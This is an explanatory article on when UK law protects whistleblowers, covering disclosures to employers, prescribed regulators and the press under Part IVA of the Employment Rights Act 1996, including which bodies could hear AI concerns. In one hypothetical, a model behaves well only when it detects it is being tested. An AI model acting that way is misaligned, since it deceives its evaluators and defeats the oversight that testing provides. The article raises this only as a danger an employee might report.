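# When UK law protects a whistleblower who goes public: the three tiers of disclosure under the Employment Rights Act 1996

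## How the law decides whether a whistleblower is protected

In British employment law, a whistleblower is a worker who passes on information about wrongdoing or danger, usually something they came across at work. An employer that punishes such a worker may have to pay compensation, but only if the worker disclosed the right kind of information to a permitted recipient. The rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (sections 43A to 43L), which covers England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has parallel provisions in its own Order (Lewis, Bowers and colleagues, *Whistleblowing Law and Practice*, 2020).

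Parliament added Part IVA to the Employment Rights Act through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, whose long title describes a law to protect people who make "certain disclosures of information in the public interest". As the word "certain" suggests, the law covers a specific category, the protected disclosure, and does not create a general right to speak out. Two rights attach to a protected disclosure. A worker can complain of any detriment, meaning harmful treatment short of dismissal, that the employer inflicts because of the disclosure. If the disclosure was the sole or main reason for sacking an employee, the dismissal is automatically unfair.

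Claims start in an Employment Tribunal. Appeals on points of law go to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), and from there to the higher courts. Employment Tribunals must follow the EAT's rulings but not each other's.

To find that a disclosure was protected, a tribunal must decide that its content qualifies under section 43B and that the worker made it to a recipient, and on the conditions, that sections 43C to 43H allow. An engineer with good evidence of a dangerous fault meets section 43B whether she shows it to her manager or to a newspaper. She needs no further justification for telling her manager, but a good deal more for telling the newspaper. A vague complaint fails section 43B even if the worker sends it only to a manager, the recipient for whom the conditions are easiest to meet.

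The main recipients form three tiers, starting with the employer. The second tier consists of prescribed persons, which are regulators and other bodies that a government order names as recipients for stated kinds of concern. Everyone else, including journalists, is in the third tier, and a disclosure to them is called a wider disclosure. Lord Justice Beatson, sitting in the Court of Appeal in 2017, described the legislation as broadly seeking to encourage employees to take disclosures to their employers, and the three tiers fit that aim. Parliament probably also reasoned that an employer can often fix the problem fastest, and that a mistaken accusation does least damage if it stays within the organisation.

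### Who counts as a worker

The Act's ordinary definition of a worker covers employees and people who contract to do work personally for someone who is not their client or customer. For whistleblowing, section 43K extends the definition to agency workers who do not set their own terms, several groups of NHS contractors, student nurses and midwives, and many trainees. Only employees can claim unfair dismissal, so other workers have to rely on the right not to suffer detriment.

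The courts have read the agency provision more broadly than its wording suggests. In *Whistleblowing* (2017), the barrister Andrew Blake describes the case of Dr Day, a trainee specialist who raised patient-safety concerns with the hospital trust that employed him and with Health Education England, which arranged his placement and paid part of his salary. The EAT rejected his claim against Health Education England because it thought someone who was already the trust's worker could not use the extended definition against anybody else. The Court of Appeal disagreed in May 2017, holding that a person can be the ordinary worker of one organisation and the extended kind of worker of another, provided that the other organisation substantially determined the terms of the work. So a contractor whom an agency places with a company may have a claim against the company as well as the agency. However,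 some contract must govern the work, and a Church of England rector's claim failed because there was none.

### Facts as well as accusations

Section 43B covers a disclosure of "information". In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained the word using a hospital as an example. "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" conveys information, while "You are not complying with health and safety requirements" is only an allegation. Tribunals then began to apply this distinction rigidly, classifying every statement as one or the other.

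The Court of Appeal considered the distinction between information and allegation in *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018). Karen Kilraine managed education projects for a London council. In a letter of December 2009, she complained of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". In an email of June 2010, she wrote that her line manager had not supported her when she reported a safeguarding issue at a school, and she quoted the manager's reply. The Employment Tribunal dismissed both as allegations rather than information. At the Employment Appeal Tribunal, Mr Justice Langstaff objected that the distinction is not in the statute and that information and allegation are very often intertwined.

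Kilraine still lost. Langstaff thought that without the word "inappropriate", the sentence in her letter contained nothing specific. The email did contain information about what the manager had said, but nothing in it tended to show that the council had broken its legal duty to have safeguarding arrangements in place. The Court of Appeal's test, as Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* summarises it, is whether the disclosure has "sufficient factual content and specificity" that it could tend to show one of the failures on the statutory list. A disclosure can include an accusation if it also gives the facts. A worker who writes down what happened, when, and who did it is in a much stronger position than one who writes only that the company is reckless.

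### The list of relevant failures

The information must tend to show at least one relevant failure. Since April 2026 there have been seven:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to any individual's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment;
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the above.

Sexual harassment is the most recent addition to the list and took effect on 6 April 2026. The government's factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025* gave that start date, and the law firm Weightmans later confirmed it. Before then, a worker who reported harassment had to present it as something else on the list, such as a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal obligation.

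The list is broad in most respects. The failure can be past, ongoing or likely to happen. It can occur abroad, under foreign law, and the wrongdoer does not have to be the employer.

But the list is closed, and it does not include conduct that is merely unethical or unwise. Blake describes *Eiger Securities v Korshunova*, in which a sales executive objected that her managing director was using her screen to deal with an outside trader without making clear that he was not her. She believed this broke the industry's rules. The EAT held that the tribunal should have identified the source of the legal obligation she had in mind. Mrs Justice Slade said the obligation need not be detailed or precise, but the worker has to believe more than that "certain actions are wrong". A worker worried about conduct that no rule yet forbids has to bring it under another heading, most plausibly danger to health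 or safety.

### Reasonable belief

A worker must have reasonably believed that the information tended to show a relevant failure, but does not have to prove that the failure happened. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), an employee reported what he took to be the crime of inciting religious hatred. No such crime existed at the time, but his disclosure still qualified because he could reasonably have thought there was one.

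Tribunals judge reasonableness objectively, but by the standard of a person in the worker's position. A junior employee presumably gets some allowance for not knowing the regulations, while a specialist who misreads data in their own field may get less.

Since 2013 the worker has also needed a reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this requirement because of an EAT decision, *Parkins v Sodexho*, about an employee who lost his job after complaining that he had to operate a machine unsupervised. The EAT held that a "legal obligation" could include one in the worker's own contract, which meant that almost any grievance about pay or duties could count as whistleblowing. Ministers wanted to keep out private disputes, but they resisted excluding all contractual complaints, arguing that a breach of one person's contract sometimes matters to others.

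Parliament did not define "in the public interest", and the leading decision on the phrase is the Court of Appeal's in *Chesterton Global Ltd v Nurmohamed* (2017). Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of the estate agents Chestertons. In 2013 the firm tied commission to profits, and he came to believe it was overstating costs in its internal accounts to pay less commission. He told two senior colleagues that the accounts were misstated by £2 million to £3 million, affecting more than 100 senior managers. The Employment Tribunal found that he was most concerned about himself but also had the other managers in mind.

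Was that the public interest, or just a private interest that a hundred people happened to share? Chestertons argued that numbers alone could never be enough and that the disclosure had to serve somebody outside the workforce. Public Concern at Work, a charity that intervened in the appeal, argued that it was enough if one other person stood to benefit. Lord Justice Underhill rejected both rules. On the charity's approach, a complaint about miscalculated holiday pay would lack protection on Monday and gain it on Tuesday if the firm hired a second affected employee overnight. He admitted to some attraction to Chestertons' argument, but thought it too absolute when the decisive issue is what a worker could reasonably believe. He told tribunals to be cautious about relying on numbers alone and suggested that they look at four things:

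- how many people's interests the disclosure served;
- what those interests were, and how badly the wrongdoing affected them;
- what kind of wrongdoing it was, deliberate wrongdoing counting for more than accidental;
- who the alleged wrongdoer was, since a large or prominent organisation more readily engages the public interest.

Nurmohamed won without any finding that the accounts were wrong. He had alleged deliberate, large-scale misstatement at a prominent business.

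Under the judgment, a tribunal should first establish whether the worker believed, at the time, that the disclosure was in the public interest, and then whether that belief was reasonable. Reasonable people can differ about the public interest, so the tribunal's own opinion does not decide the matter. The worker can later justify the belief with reasons they had not thought of when they made the disclosure, but a worker who can give no credible reason may have trouble persuading a tribunal that they held the belief. The public interest does not have to be the worker's main motive.

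Tribunals still get this wrong. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered the case of an accountant whose firm had asked a subcontractor to review her work because of her mistakes. She looked him up in the companies register and found that he was still listed as a company director although he had been disqualified from acting as one. He was also not a member of the accountants' professional body she had checked. She raised these points at work on 8 June 2020, and the firm dismissed her three days later. The Employment Tribunal found that she had acted in her own interest during a workplace feud and had not established any crime, breach or concealment.

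Lord Fairley, the EAT's President, held that the tribunal had gone wrong on both points. It had concentrated on her motive and never made a clear finding about whether she believed the disclosure was in the public interest. She might still have genuinely believed that even if her only aim was to discredit the subcontractor. The tribunal also recorded an opinion about whether the alleged failures had happened, when it should have decided what she believed and whether someone in her position could reasonably believe it.

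The ruling helped her only a little. Her dismissal claim still failed, because there was ample evidence that the firm sacked her over her work and her relations with the subcontractor. The EAT sent the detriment claim to a fresh tribunal, which must decide afresh whether she made a protected disclosure at all. *Bibescu* is good authority on how to assess a worker's belief, but it does not show how often that assessment will favour someone who went looking for damaging information about a colleague.

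### Motive after 2013

Before 2013, a tribunal's interest in Bibescu's motive would have been far easier to defend. Every route except disclosure to a legal adviser then required good faith, and in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2004) the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that a worker lost protection if their predominant purpose was an ulterior one, such as personal antagonism. For disclosures made from 25 June 2013, good faith is no longer a condition of protection, but a tribunal that finds bad faith can cut compensation by up to 25%.

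According to Blake, the government made the change because it thought that requiring both public interest and good faith might deter people from blowing the whistle. In *Chesterton*, however, Lord Justice Underhill said that nothing the parties had shown the Court of Appeal explained the change. A worker with a grudge can now win, though possibly with reduced compensation. Judgments about disclosures made before the reform need careful reading, because a worker who lost then for lack of good faith might win today.

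### Disclosures that break the law

Under section 43B(3) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a criminal offence by making it. This applies even if the evidence is strong and the worker's belief is sincere, and there is no exception for serious wrongdoing. The standard example is an official who leaks material in breach of the Official Secrets Acts. Some offences depend on who receives the information, so a worker might commit a crime by telling a journalist something they could lawfully have told an authorised official.

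The exclusion concerns crimes, whereas breaking a confidentiality clause is ordinarily a matter of contract. Section 43J makes such a clause void so far as it purports to stop a worker making a protected disclosure. A separate exclusion, in section 43B(4), covers legal advice. A lawyer who learns of wrongdoing from a client seeking advice cannot make a qualifying disclosure of information over which the client could claim privilege.

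### The permitted recipients

Once a disclosure qualifies, everything turns on who received it. The conditions below come on top of section 43B.

| Recipient | Section | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (first tier) | 43C | None; using a procedure the employer has authorised counts as telling the employer |
| Another responsible person | 43C | Reasonable belief that the failure is solely or mainly that person's conduct or legal responsibility |
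| Legal adviser | 43D | The worker is obtaining legal advice |
| Government minister | 43E | Ministers appointed the employer, or any of its members, under legislation |
| Prescribed person (second tier) | 43F | Reasonable belief that the failure is within that body's remit and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press (third tier) | 43G | Reasonable belief in substantial truth; no purpose of personal gain; one of three preconditions (feared retaliation, feared cover-up or an earlier report); disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances |
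| Anyone else, for an exceptionally serious failure (third tier) | 43H | As for 43G, but the exceptional seriousness of the failure replaces the precondition |

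## Telling the employer or a regulator

A worker who tells their employer only has to satisfy section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, because section 43C adds no test of truth, motive or reasonableness. Suppose an analyst finds a spreadsheet in which failed safety tests seem to be recorded as passes. She can take it to her manager even if she thinks there may be an innocent explanation, because she only needs to reasonably believe that it tends to show a relevant failure.

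Part IVA does not specify who counts as the employer when the employer is a company. A line manager or director is the obvious choice, and a colleague with no responsibility for the matter is a much weaker one. Agency workers can often make a first-tier disclosure to the company where they work, because section 43K(2) treats that company as an employer if it substantially determined their terms of engagement.

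The worker can also go directly to another person or organisation if they reasonably believe that the failure is solely or mainly that party's conduct or legal responsibility. Suppose a worker at a data-labelling firm realises that a client, an AI developer, has sent over medical records it seems to have obtained unlawfully. He can tell the developer on the same terms as he could tell his own employer. If the labelling firm had obtained the records itself, the failure would not be mainly the developer's, and he could not rely on this rule. The rule covers disclosure only to the person responsible, so he could not use it to warn the developer's customers or investors.

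### The employer's own procedure

Section 43C(2) lets an employer widen the first tier. If its whistleblowing procedure authorises staff to report to somebody outside the company, such as an external hotline, a disclosure under that procedure counts as a disclosure to the employer. The Act does not limit whom the employer can name. An AI company could name the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and its staff could then report to the Institute without meeting the extra conditions for disclosures to regulators.

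The worker has to follow the procedure, though. If the policy limits the hotline to complaints about fraud, section 43C(2) may well not cover a worker who calls about a safety hazard. A call that follows the procedure counts as telling the employer throughout Part IVA, so it can also serve as the earlier report that is one of the preconditions for going to the press.

### An email to all staff

An email to the whole workforce is harder to classify because it reaches both the directors and people in other departments who are not the employer in any ordinary sense. Tribunals face a similar difficulty when a worker sends one letter to many recipients.

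The Employment Tribunal considered an all-staff email in *J Atkinson v The Claims Protection Agency Ltd T/a My Claim Group* (2026). According to *All-staff email from disgruntled employee was not protected disclosure* (Rose, 2026), Atkinson resigned in October 2025 when the firm appointed somebody else as head of data. He then withdrew his resignation and lodged a grievance, alleging that the firm was downgrading his job because of his disability. In early December he demanded £1 million from the firm to settle his complaints and threatened to report it to its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The firm refused to settle and soon afterwards rejected the grievance. A week later he emailed all staff under a subject line that began "Why I wasn't at the Christmas party". The firm commissioned an outside investigation and dismissed him after a disciplinary hearing that he did not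 attend.

Atkinson claimed automatically unfair dismissal and applied for interim relief, an early order that protects an employee's position until the full hearing. To get it, he had to show a "pretty good chance" of winning, and Employment Judge Batten thought he had not. She thought the email was about personal gain and meant to push the firm to settle, so a tribunal would be unlikely to find that he reasonably believed it was in the public interest. She also thought the firm had probably dismissed him for how he conducted the dispute, including earlier emails to senior managers, although she accepted that the all-staff email might have had some influence.

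So the application failed on the worker's belief and on the reason for dismissal. As Rose reports the decision, it did not depend on who received the email, and it is not authority for the view that telling colleagues takes a disclosure outside section 43C. The tribunal was also only predicting the result of a full hearing, and its rulings do not bind other tribunals.

The judge took personal gain into account, which bars protection for a wider disclosure, but section 43C contains no such bar. In a disclosure to the employer, personal gain matters only as evidence of what the worker believed, and the EAT held in *Bibescu* that a self-interested worker may still genuinely believe that a disclosure serves the public. The inference that Atkinson lacked that belief looks fairly strong, given the £1 million demand a few weeks earlier and an email that the judge described as general complaints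 about how the firm had treated him. A worker who has both a real safety concern and a pay dispute would do well to raise them in separate emails, and to address the safety one to a named manager.

### Lawyers and ministers

Section 43D protects any disclosure that qualifies under section 43B if the worker makes it to a legal adviser in the course of obtaining legal advice. There is no further condition, so a worker can safely consult a lawyer before telling anyone else. A chat with a friend who is a solicitor would probably not count, because the worker has to be seeking advice.

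Section 43E covers people who work for an individual appointed by ministers under legislation, or for a body with at least one member appointed that way. These workers can tell a UK or Scottish minister, again without any condition beyond section 43B. The section does not cover employees of a private AI company, so if one of them writes to the Technology Secretary as a minister, that is a wider disclosure. However, most ministers are also MPs, who are on the list of prescribed persons.

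### Telling a prescribed person

A disclosure to a regulator or other prescribed person requires two beliefs that a disclosure to the employer does not. The worker must reasonably believe that the relevant failure falls within the matters for which the order lists that body. They must also reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true.

The second belief is the bigger additional requirement. The analyst with the spreadsheet could tell her manager because the document pointed towards a failure. To be protected when she tells a regulator that her company falsified its safety tests, she must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. The same standard applies to a disclosure to the press.

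She can make this easier by leaving out the accusation. If she reports only that 14 results changed from "fail" to "pass" on a certain date, and that she can find no record of a retest, those facts are all she has to believe. But her report must still contain enough to tend to show a relevant failure, and Kilraine lost because her statements did not.

Under section 43F, a worker can go to the right regulator without telling the employer first, even if the employer's policy requires staff to raise concerns internally first. Protection does not depend on the worker fearing retaliation or a cover-up, and the ban on personal gain and the reasonableness test for wider disclosures do not apply. The Act mentions compliance with an authorised procedure as a factor only for certain wider disclosures, under section 43G.

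CIISA (2026), a standards body for the creative industries that recently joined the list, invites reports from people who do not feel able to raise an issue within the organisation concerned, or who think it dealt with their concern badly. Legal protection does not depend on either condition, though some official descriptions, like this one, could give that impression.

### How the list works

The Secretary of State decides who is a prescribed person by making an order. The current one is *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014), which replaced a 1999 order and has been amended many times by ministers. Its table had roughly ninety entries in April 2026, with the recipients in one column and the matters each can receive disclosures about in the other. The Information Commissioner's remit is a single line about data protection and freedom of information, while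 the FCA's runs to about twenty paragraphs.

The entry for "a member of the House of Commons" covers "any matter specified in this column", so an MP can receive any concern that another body on the list can. This helps a worker who knows that a regulator on the list covers their concern but not which one. The wording does not limit workers to their own constituency MP. Members of the Scottish Parliament have had an equivalent entry since December 2022, but members of the House of Lords have none. If a concern fits no entry on the list, telling an MP about it is a wider disclosure.

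The government publishes a plain-language guide to the list of bodies that can receive disclosures, and in it warns workers to make sure they have chosen the correct one. Only the order that sets out the list has legal force, and the guide does not always match it. Under the order, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can receive health and safety concerns only about industries and activities for which it is the enforcing authority. The guide lists the industries and the health and safety concerns separately, so a reader could easily conclude that HSE takes concerns about any workplace.

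A body on the list will not necessarily do much with a report. In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, the business minister Dearden (2026) described many prescribed persons as regulators that can investigate and take enforcement action, but a fair number are not. The NSPCC, for example, is a children's charity. Under the government's guidance for prescribed persons, most of them must publish each year how many whistleblowing disclosures they received and on how many they decided to take further action. MPs and ministers are exempt. The worker's protection depends on what they believed when they made the report, so they keep it even if the body takes no action.

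### The 2026 changes

The most recent amendment came into force on 2 June 2026. Ministers had made the order on 28 April and laid it before Parliament on 1 May, according to the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026). The government's change log for the list records that it added some new prescribed persons and altered the remits of some existing ones. The additions include:

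- the Solicitors Regulation Authority;
- the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security;
- CIISA, for film, television, music and theatre.

A body can supervise an industry for years without being a prescribed person, as both regulators did. Until June 2026, a security guard who reported unlicensed colleagues to the Security Industry Authority was making a wider disclosure, even though the SIA regulates the industry. A listing can also be limited to particular functions. The SIA's covers its work on private security, and the government plans to extend it to Martyn's Law, which concerns the protection of public premises, when that law takes effect, probably in spring 2027 (SIA, 2026). Aileen Armstrong, executive director at the solicitors' regulator, the SRA, stressed that the change in status should help everyone who works in a law firm, including people who are not solicitors.

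The law firm Wiggin (2026) describes CIISA as "very much not an investigatory or disciplinary body". CIISA planned to launch its reporting service in September 2026. At first, it would gather information about behaviour across the sector and would not act on individual cases. A film worker who reports harassment to CIISA may therefore gain legal protection but see no action taken against the harasser. It helps workers who want a danger stopped to check what a listed body can do, as well as whether it is on the list.

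### Which bodies can hear concerns about AI

Several entries in the order cover problems that an employee of an AI company might discover. The remits below are as of April 2026, and the examples are illustrative.

| Concern | Listed recipient | Limit of the remit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on personal data without a lawful basis | Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection law |
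| Danger to staff, or to the public from the company's work | HSE or the local authority, depending on which enforces health and safety law for that activity | The danger to the public must arise from, or in connection with, the activities of people at work |
| Illegal content that an AI feature produces on an online platform | Ofcom, the communications regulator | The service must be one that the Online Safety Act 2023 regulates |
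| Misleading consumers about a product, or shutting out competitors | Competition and Markets Authority | Harm to consumers' interests, or competition in UK markets |
| A recruitment tool that discriminates | Equality and Human Rights Commission | Compliance with equality and human rights law |
| A faulty model that a bank uses to make lending decisions | FCA | Mainly financial business and the firms that conduct it |
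| Deceiving investors, or selling a dangerous consumer product | Business Secretary | Company fraud and misconduct; consumer safety |
| A chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves | Children's Commissioner or NSPCC | Children's welfare, in broad terms |

No entry covers AI safety as such. The April 2026 list included neither the AI Security Institute nor the Technology Secretary, and none of the three additions named above concerns AI. The June order also changed some existing remits, so a worker should check the current text before relying on any entry.

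The gap matters most for the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers. Suppose an employee has evidence that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, and that the company is about to release it anyway. No personal data has leaked and no consumer has yet been harmed. The most promising description is the one for local authorities that enforce health and safety law, because it also covers risks that people's work creates for the public. People train and release models as part of their work, and the description does not require the danger to be at the workplace.

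A tribunal might not accept this. The description comes from an entry about workplace inspectors, and an employer could argue that nobody would expect a council's environmental health team to deal with a deceptive language model. The employee could fairly reply that the test in section 43F is whether the failure falls within the words of the remit, or whether they reasonably believed it did, not whether the recipient has the right expertise. An MP would be a better choice than the council because an MP can put questions to ministers. The same description also covers disclosures to an MP, since it appears in the column.

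Biological risks may fit more easily. The Health Secretary's entry includes protecting the public in England from disease or other dangers to health, under the *National Health Service Act 2006*. An employee who finds that a model gives real help with making a pathogen could plausibly report it under that entry. It is much harder to find an entry that covers less direct worries, such as a company racing ahead of its competitors or weakening its internal safety team.

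### A report to the wrong regulator

Imagine an engineer at an AI company in London who finds that its medical chatbot has failed tests for dangerous advice, while the company tells the public it passed. She has good evidence, which she reasonably believes is substantially true. Without telling anyone at work, she sends the test results, which contain no personal data, to the Information Commissioner, whom she thinks of as the technology regulator. The company finds out and dismisses her.

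The Information Commissioner is a prescribed person, but only for data protection and freedom of information. The engineer must first have reasonably believed that her concern fell within that remit. If she had sensible grounds for thinking that the tests used real patients' records unlawfully, and that was the failure she was reporting, section 43F would protect her even if she turned out to be wrong. It would not protect her if she never checked what the Commissioner deals with.

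Her disclosure is then a wider disclosure, and a tribunal has to judge it under section 43G or 43H, as it would if she had written to a newspaper. She already meets the condition about substantial truth, and she had nothing to gain personally. But section 43G also requires one of the three preconditions:

- **An earlier report.** She had made none, either to her employer or to a prescribed person under section 43F.
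- **A feared cover-up.** This is available only where nobody on the list is prescribed in relation to the failure. Here the Competition and Markets Authority could probably have heard about the misleading claims, and the local authority about the danger to the public.
- **Feared retaliation.** She could rely on this if, when she sent the results, she reasonably believed that her employer would subject her to a detriment for telling it or the right regulator.

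Without evidence of that fear, she loses under section 43G, even if her report was accurate. She would then have to show under section 43H that the failure was exceptionally serious. Under either section, her disclosure would also have to be reasonable in all the circumstances, and choosing a public regulator over a newspaper would presumably help her show that it was.

If she sent the same results to the right regulator the next day, section 43F could protect that new disclosure. Sending them again would not make the first disclosure protected, and the company could argue that it dismissed her for writing to the Information Commissioner.

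Section 43F protects a worker who reasonably misjudges which matters a prescribed person covers, but the recipient must be a prescribed person. An employee who writes to the AI Security Institute, reasonably believing that it is one, is still making a wider disclosure unless the employer's own procedure authorises disclosure to the Institute.

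## The conditions for telling anyone else: truth, motive and the three preconditions

A wider disclosure can be a post on social media as well as a tip to a media organisation. *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the government's guidance, treats both as disclosures to a third party. Telling the police, a customer, a campaign group or a regulator that is not on ministers' list of prescribed persons can also be a wider disclosure. Some of these recipients are much easier to justify than others, which matters for the reasonableness test, but the conditions on truth, motive and preconditions are the same for all of them.

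Section 43G(1) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* has four conditions, and the worker must meet every one:

- the worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, are substantially true;
- the worker does not make the disclosure for purposes of personal gain;
- at least one of the three preconditions in section 43G(2) exists;
- it is reasonable, in all the circumstances, for the worker to make the disclosure.

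Some of the older cases turned on good faith, which is no longer a condition.

These conditions apply only to a disclosure that already qualifies under section 43B. Greening (2023), in *Protected disclosures*, warns lawyers not to treat "qualifying" and "protected" as synonyms. The difference rarely matters when a worker tells the employer, but a disclosure to a journalist can qualify and still have no protection. In *Mr A Dunn v Altrad Services Limited*, the Employment Tribunal split section 43G into separate questions. It distinguished what the worker believed from whether the belief was reasonable, and considered personal gain and the earlier report separately. A worker who fails on any one of these questions loses, even if the others are satisfied.

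### Substantially true

Suppose a royalties clerk at a publisher notices that an author whose contract promises 10% of sales has been getting 8%. She checks five more authors and finds the same gap for three of them. This tends to show that the publisher is breaking its contracts, and she can take her findings to her manager straight away, even though a later amendment might explain the gap. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal called "tends to show" a fairly low threshold.

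To tell a newspaper that the publisher is underpaying its authors, she must reasonably believe that this is substantially true. An unexplained pattern in a small sample may not be enough, but her case would be much stronger if she had looked for amendments and found none. The Act does not define "substantially", but it presumably allows mistakes of detail, such as saying that 400 authors lost money when the true number is 340. She also does not have to be right about the underpayment, because tribunals must not judge a disclosure with hindsight. Lewis and colleagues take this rule from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Jesudason* (2020).

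How much a worker must know for a belief to be reasonable depends partly on who the worker is. Dr Ihab Korashi, a gynaecologist at a Welsh NHS trust, thought a consultant in his department, "Mr A" in the judgment, was not competent. In January 2005 he complained about the treatment of six patients to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors but was not then a prescribed person. In May 2006 he went to the police about four deaths that he linked to Mr A and attributed to gross negligence.

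Judge McMullen, who gave the EAT's judgment, imagined a healthy young man who goes into hospital with a sports injury and dies on the operating table. A lay observer might reasonably believe that somebody had breached their duty. The same belief might be unreasonable for an experienced surgeon, who knows the risks of the procedure and may know more about what happened in the theatre. A tribunal should respect the surgeon's trained opinion, but it will expect the surgeon to look at all the material, including the patient's records, before making the disclosure.

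McMullen gave this example while discussing section 43B and came back to it when he considered the allegations to the police. A professor who reviewed the four deaths for the trust found no connection with Mr A's competence, and Mr A had not operated on three of the patients. The professor thought Korashi had made his allegation without knowing what was in the hospital records. The EAT held that the Employment Tribunal could properly find that Korashi had no reasonable belief in what he told the police.

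Barristers at Doughty Street Chambers suggest that a tribunal would more readily accept an accountant's belief that a company was evading tax than a cleaner's, and would probably expect the cleaner to take further steps to verify it. The cleaner seems to get less latitude than the expert, whereas McMullen's layman got more. The two examples are compatible if what matters is how much a person can infer from the facts they see. Anybody can see that a healthy man should not die of a knee operation, but someone who cannot read accounts can infer little from them. A cleaner who went to the press without asking someone who could read the accounts would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

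### One false allegation among several true ones

Korashi's barrister argued that it was enough for the gist of the complaint, that Mr A was not properly qualified, to be substantially true. The trust's barrister replied with the example of a scattergun disclosure in which one point meets the standard and nine do not. Neither side could find any authority on the question.

The EAT preferred the trust's argument. It accepted that tribunals should read the legislation generously towards whistleblowers, but reasoned that the Act places more responsibility on workers the further they go from their employer. It concluded that a worker must reasonably believe every allegation to be substantially true. The requirement is easier to meet for a worker who tells the employer. Korashi had also sent the trust a letter listing 120 patients, and the trust conceded that it could satisfy the reasonable belief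 requirements of sections 43B and 43C even if he reasonably believed only some of it.

The ruling on allegations was not necessary to the decision, because Korashi had already lost on good faith. McMullen said that what followed would matter only if the EAT had to decide it. A future tribunal could therefore apply a less strict test. The words "any allegation contained in it" support the EAT's reading, but "substantially" could arguably describe the disclosure as a whole, so that one careless allegation in a forty-page dossier would not remove the worker's protection. Unless a court adopts that reading, it is risky to include anything the worker only suspects. The royalties clerk could give the newspaper her figures and leave out her theory that the finance director is taking the money.

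Complaining internally first can make the condition on truth harder to meet. XpertHR's *The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, a commentary from the time the Act came into force, points out that any reply from the employer will affect whether the worker's belief is still reasonable. XpertHR made this point about disclosures to regulators, but section 43G uses the same words. If the publisher shows the clerk a signed amendment that cuts the royalty to 8%, she can hardly still believe that it broke the contract. A bare denial should count for much less. In Korashi's case, an investigator for the trust had reported that the hospital treated four of the six patients correctly. The EAT thought Korashi had read the report by March 2005, when he sent the GMC more information, and regarded this as relevant to whether his belief was reasonable.

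### Personal gain

Section 43G(1)(c) excludes disclosures that a worker makes "for purposes of personal gain". The test is why the worker made the disclosure, so receiving money afterwards does not in itself exclude it. MPs had discussed tests of both purpose and result in 1996, when they considered a whistleblowing Bill that never became law but was a forerunner of the 1998 Act. That Bill would have barred disclosures made principally for payment or personal gain. Hansard records a Commons debate that March in which Andrew Robathan asked whether someone could blow the whistle and sell the story later. Don Touhig, the Bill's promoter, said he could not wholly discount that possibility. Hansard for 12 July lists amendments that would have replaced the test of purpose with a test of whether the worker had gained from the disclosure. In 1998 Parliament chose a test of purpose, but without the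 word "principally".

There seems to be no appellate decision on what counts as personal gain, so most of the hard cases are open to argument.

A newspaper fee is probably the simplest case. If the royalties clerk asks for £5,000 before she hands over the documents, she will find it very hard to deny that gain was one of her purposes. If she would have handed them over for nothing, and took the money because the paper offered it, she could argue that the condition applies only to a worker's predominant purpose, which is how the Court of Appeal interpreted good faith in *Street*. The publisher could answer that the 1996 Bill included a word that limited the condition in this way, and that section 43G does not. Neither argument is conclusive, and a worker who wants to be safe should refuse the fee. Repayment of a train fare is not a gain in any ordinary sense, though again no court seems to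 have said so.

If the newspaper sends her an unexpected cheque a month later, payment cannot have been her purpose when she spoke. The cheque might still weaken her case, because the publisher would ask whether she had really expected nothing.

A book advance is a harder case, because the book is itself a disclosure. Suppose the clerk tells a newspaper without payment and sells her memoirs a year later. The sale does not remove any protection for what she told the newspaper, but the memoirs would need to meet section 43G separately, which is difficult because she wrote them under a contract that pays her. The book would count as a disclosure even to readers who already know the story, because section 43L(3) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* treats drawing someone's attention to information they already have as disclosing it. She could say that she wrote the book to warn other authors and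 that the advance was incidental, which would be more convincing if she gave the advance to charity.

A worker who bets that the company's share price will fall, and then leaks the bad news, has acted for personal gain. The disclosure may also fail at an earlier stage, because passing on inside information about a listed company can be a crime, and section 43B(3) excludes criminal disclosures. According to XpertHR, Lord Borrie, one of the 1998 Act's main sponsors, told Parliament that an employer who relies on that exclusion must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. An employer would therefore probably prefer to argue personal gain. In *Korashi* both sides accepted that the worker must show that he meets the conditions for a wider disclosure, which suggests that the worker also bears the burden of proof on personal gain. Owning shares in a competitor should not matter unless the worker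 spoke in order to profit from them.

In *Chesterton*, Nurmohamed's complaint was partly about his own commission, but section 43G did not apply because he told only senior colleagues. If he had gone to a newspaper to pressure the firm into paying, the firm would surely have accused him of seeking personal gain. He could have replied that recovering money the firm already owed him was not a gain. That seems the better argument if he wanted only what was due to him and everyone else. It would be much weaker if he had first offered to keep quiet in return for a settlement.

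### Rewards under statute

Section 43L(2) requires tribunals to disregard "any reward payable by or under any enactment", presumably because legislatures offer rewards to bring information out, and it would make little sense to remove protection from people who respond. The exception has limited effect within Britain because the bar on personal gain does not apply to a worker who tells the right regulator.

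Foreign rewards matter more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers large sums. *Has there ever been a better time to be a whistleblower?*, published by the law firm Kingsley Napley in 2016, noted reports that the SEC had offered $8.25 million to a former bank risk officer, who refused it. The SEC is not a prescribed person in Britain, so a British worker who reports to it normally makes a wider disclosure and must show that personal gain was not the purpose.

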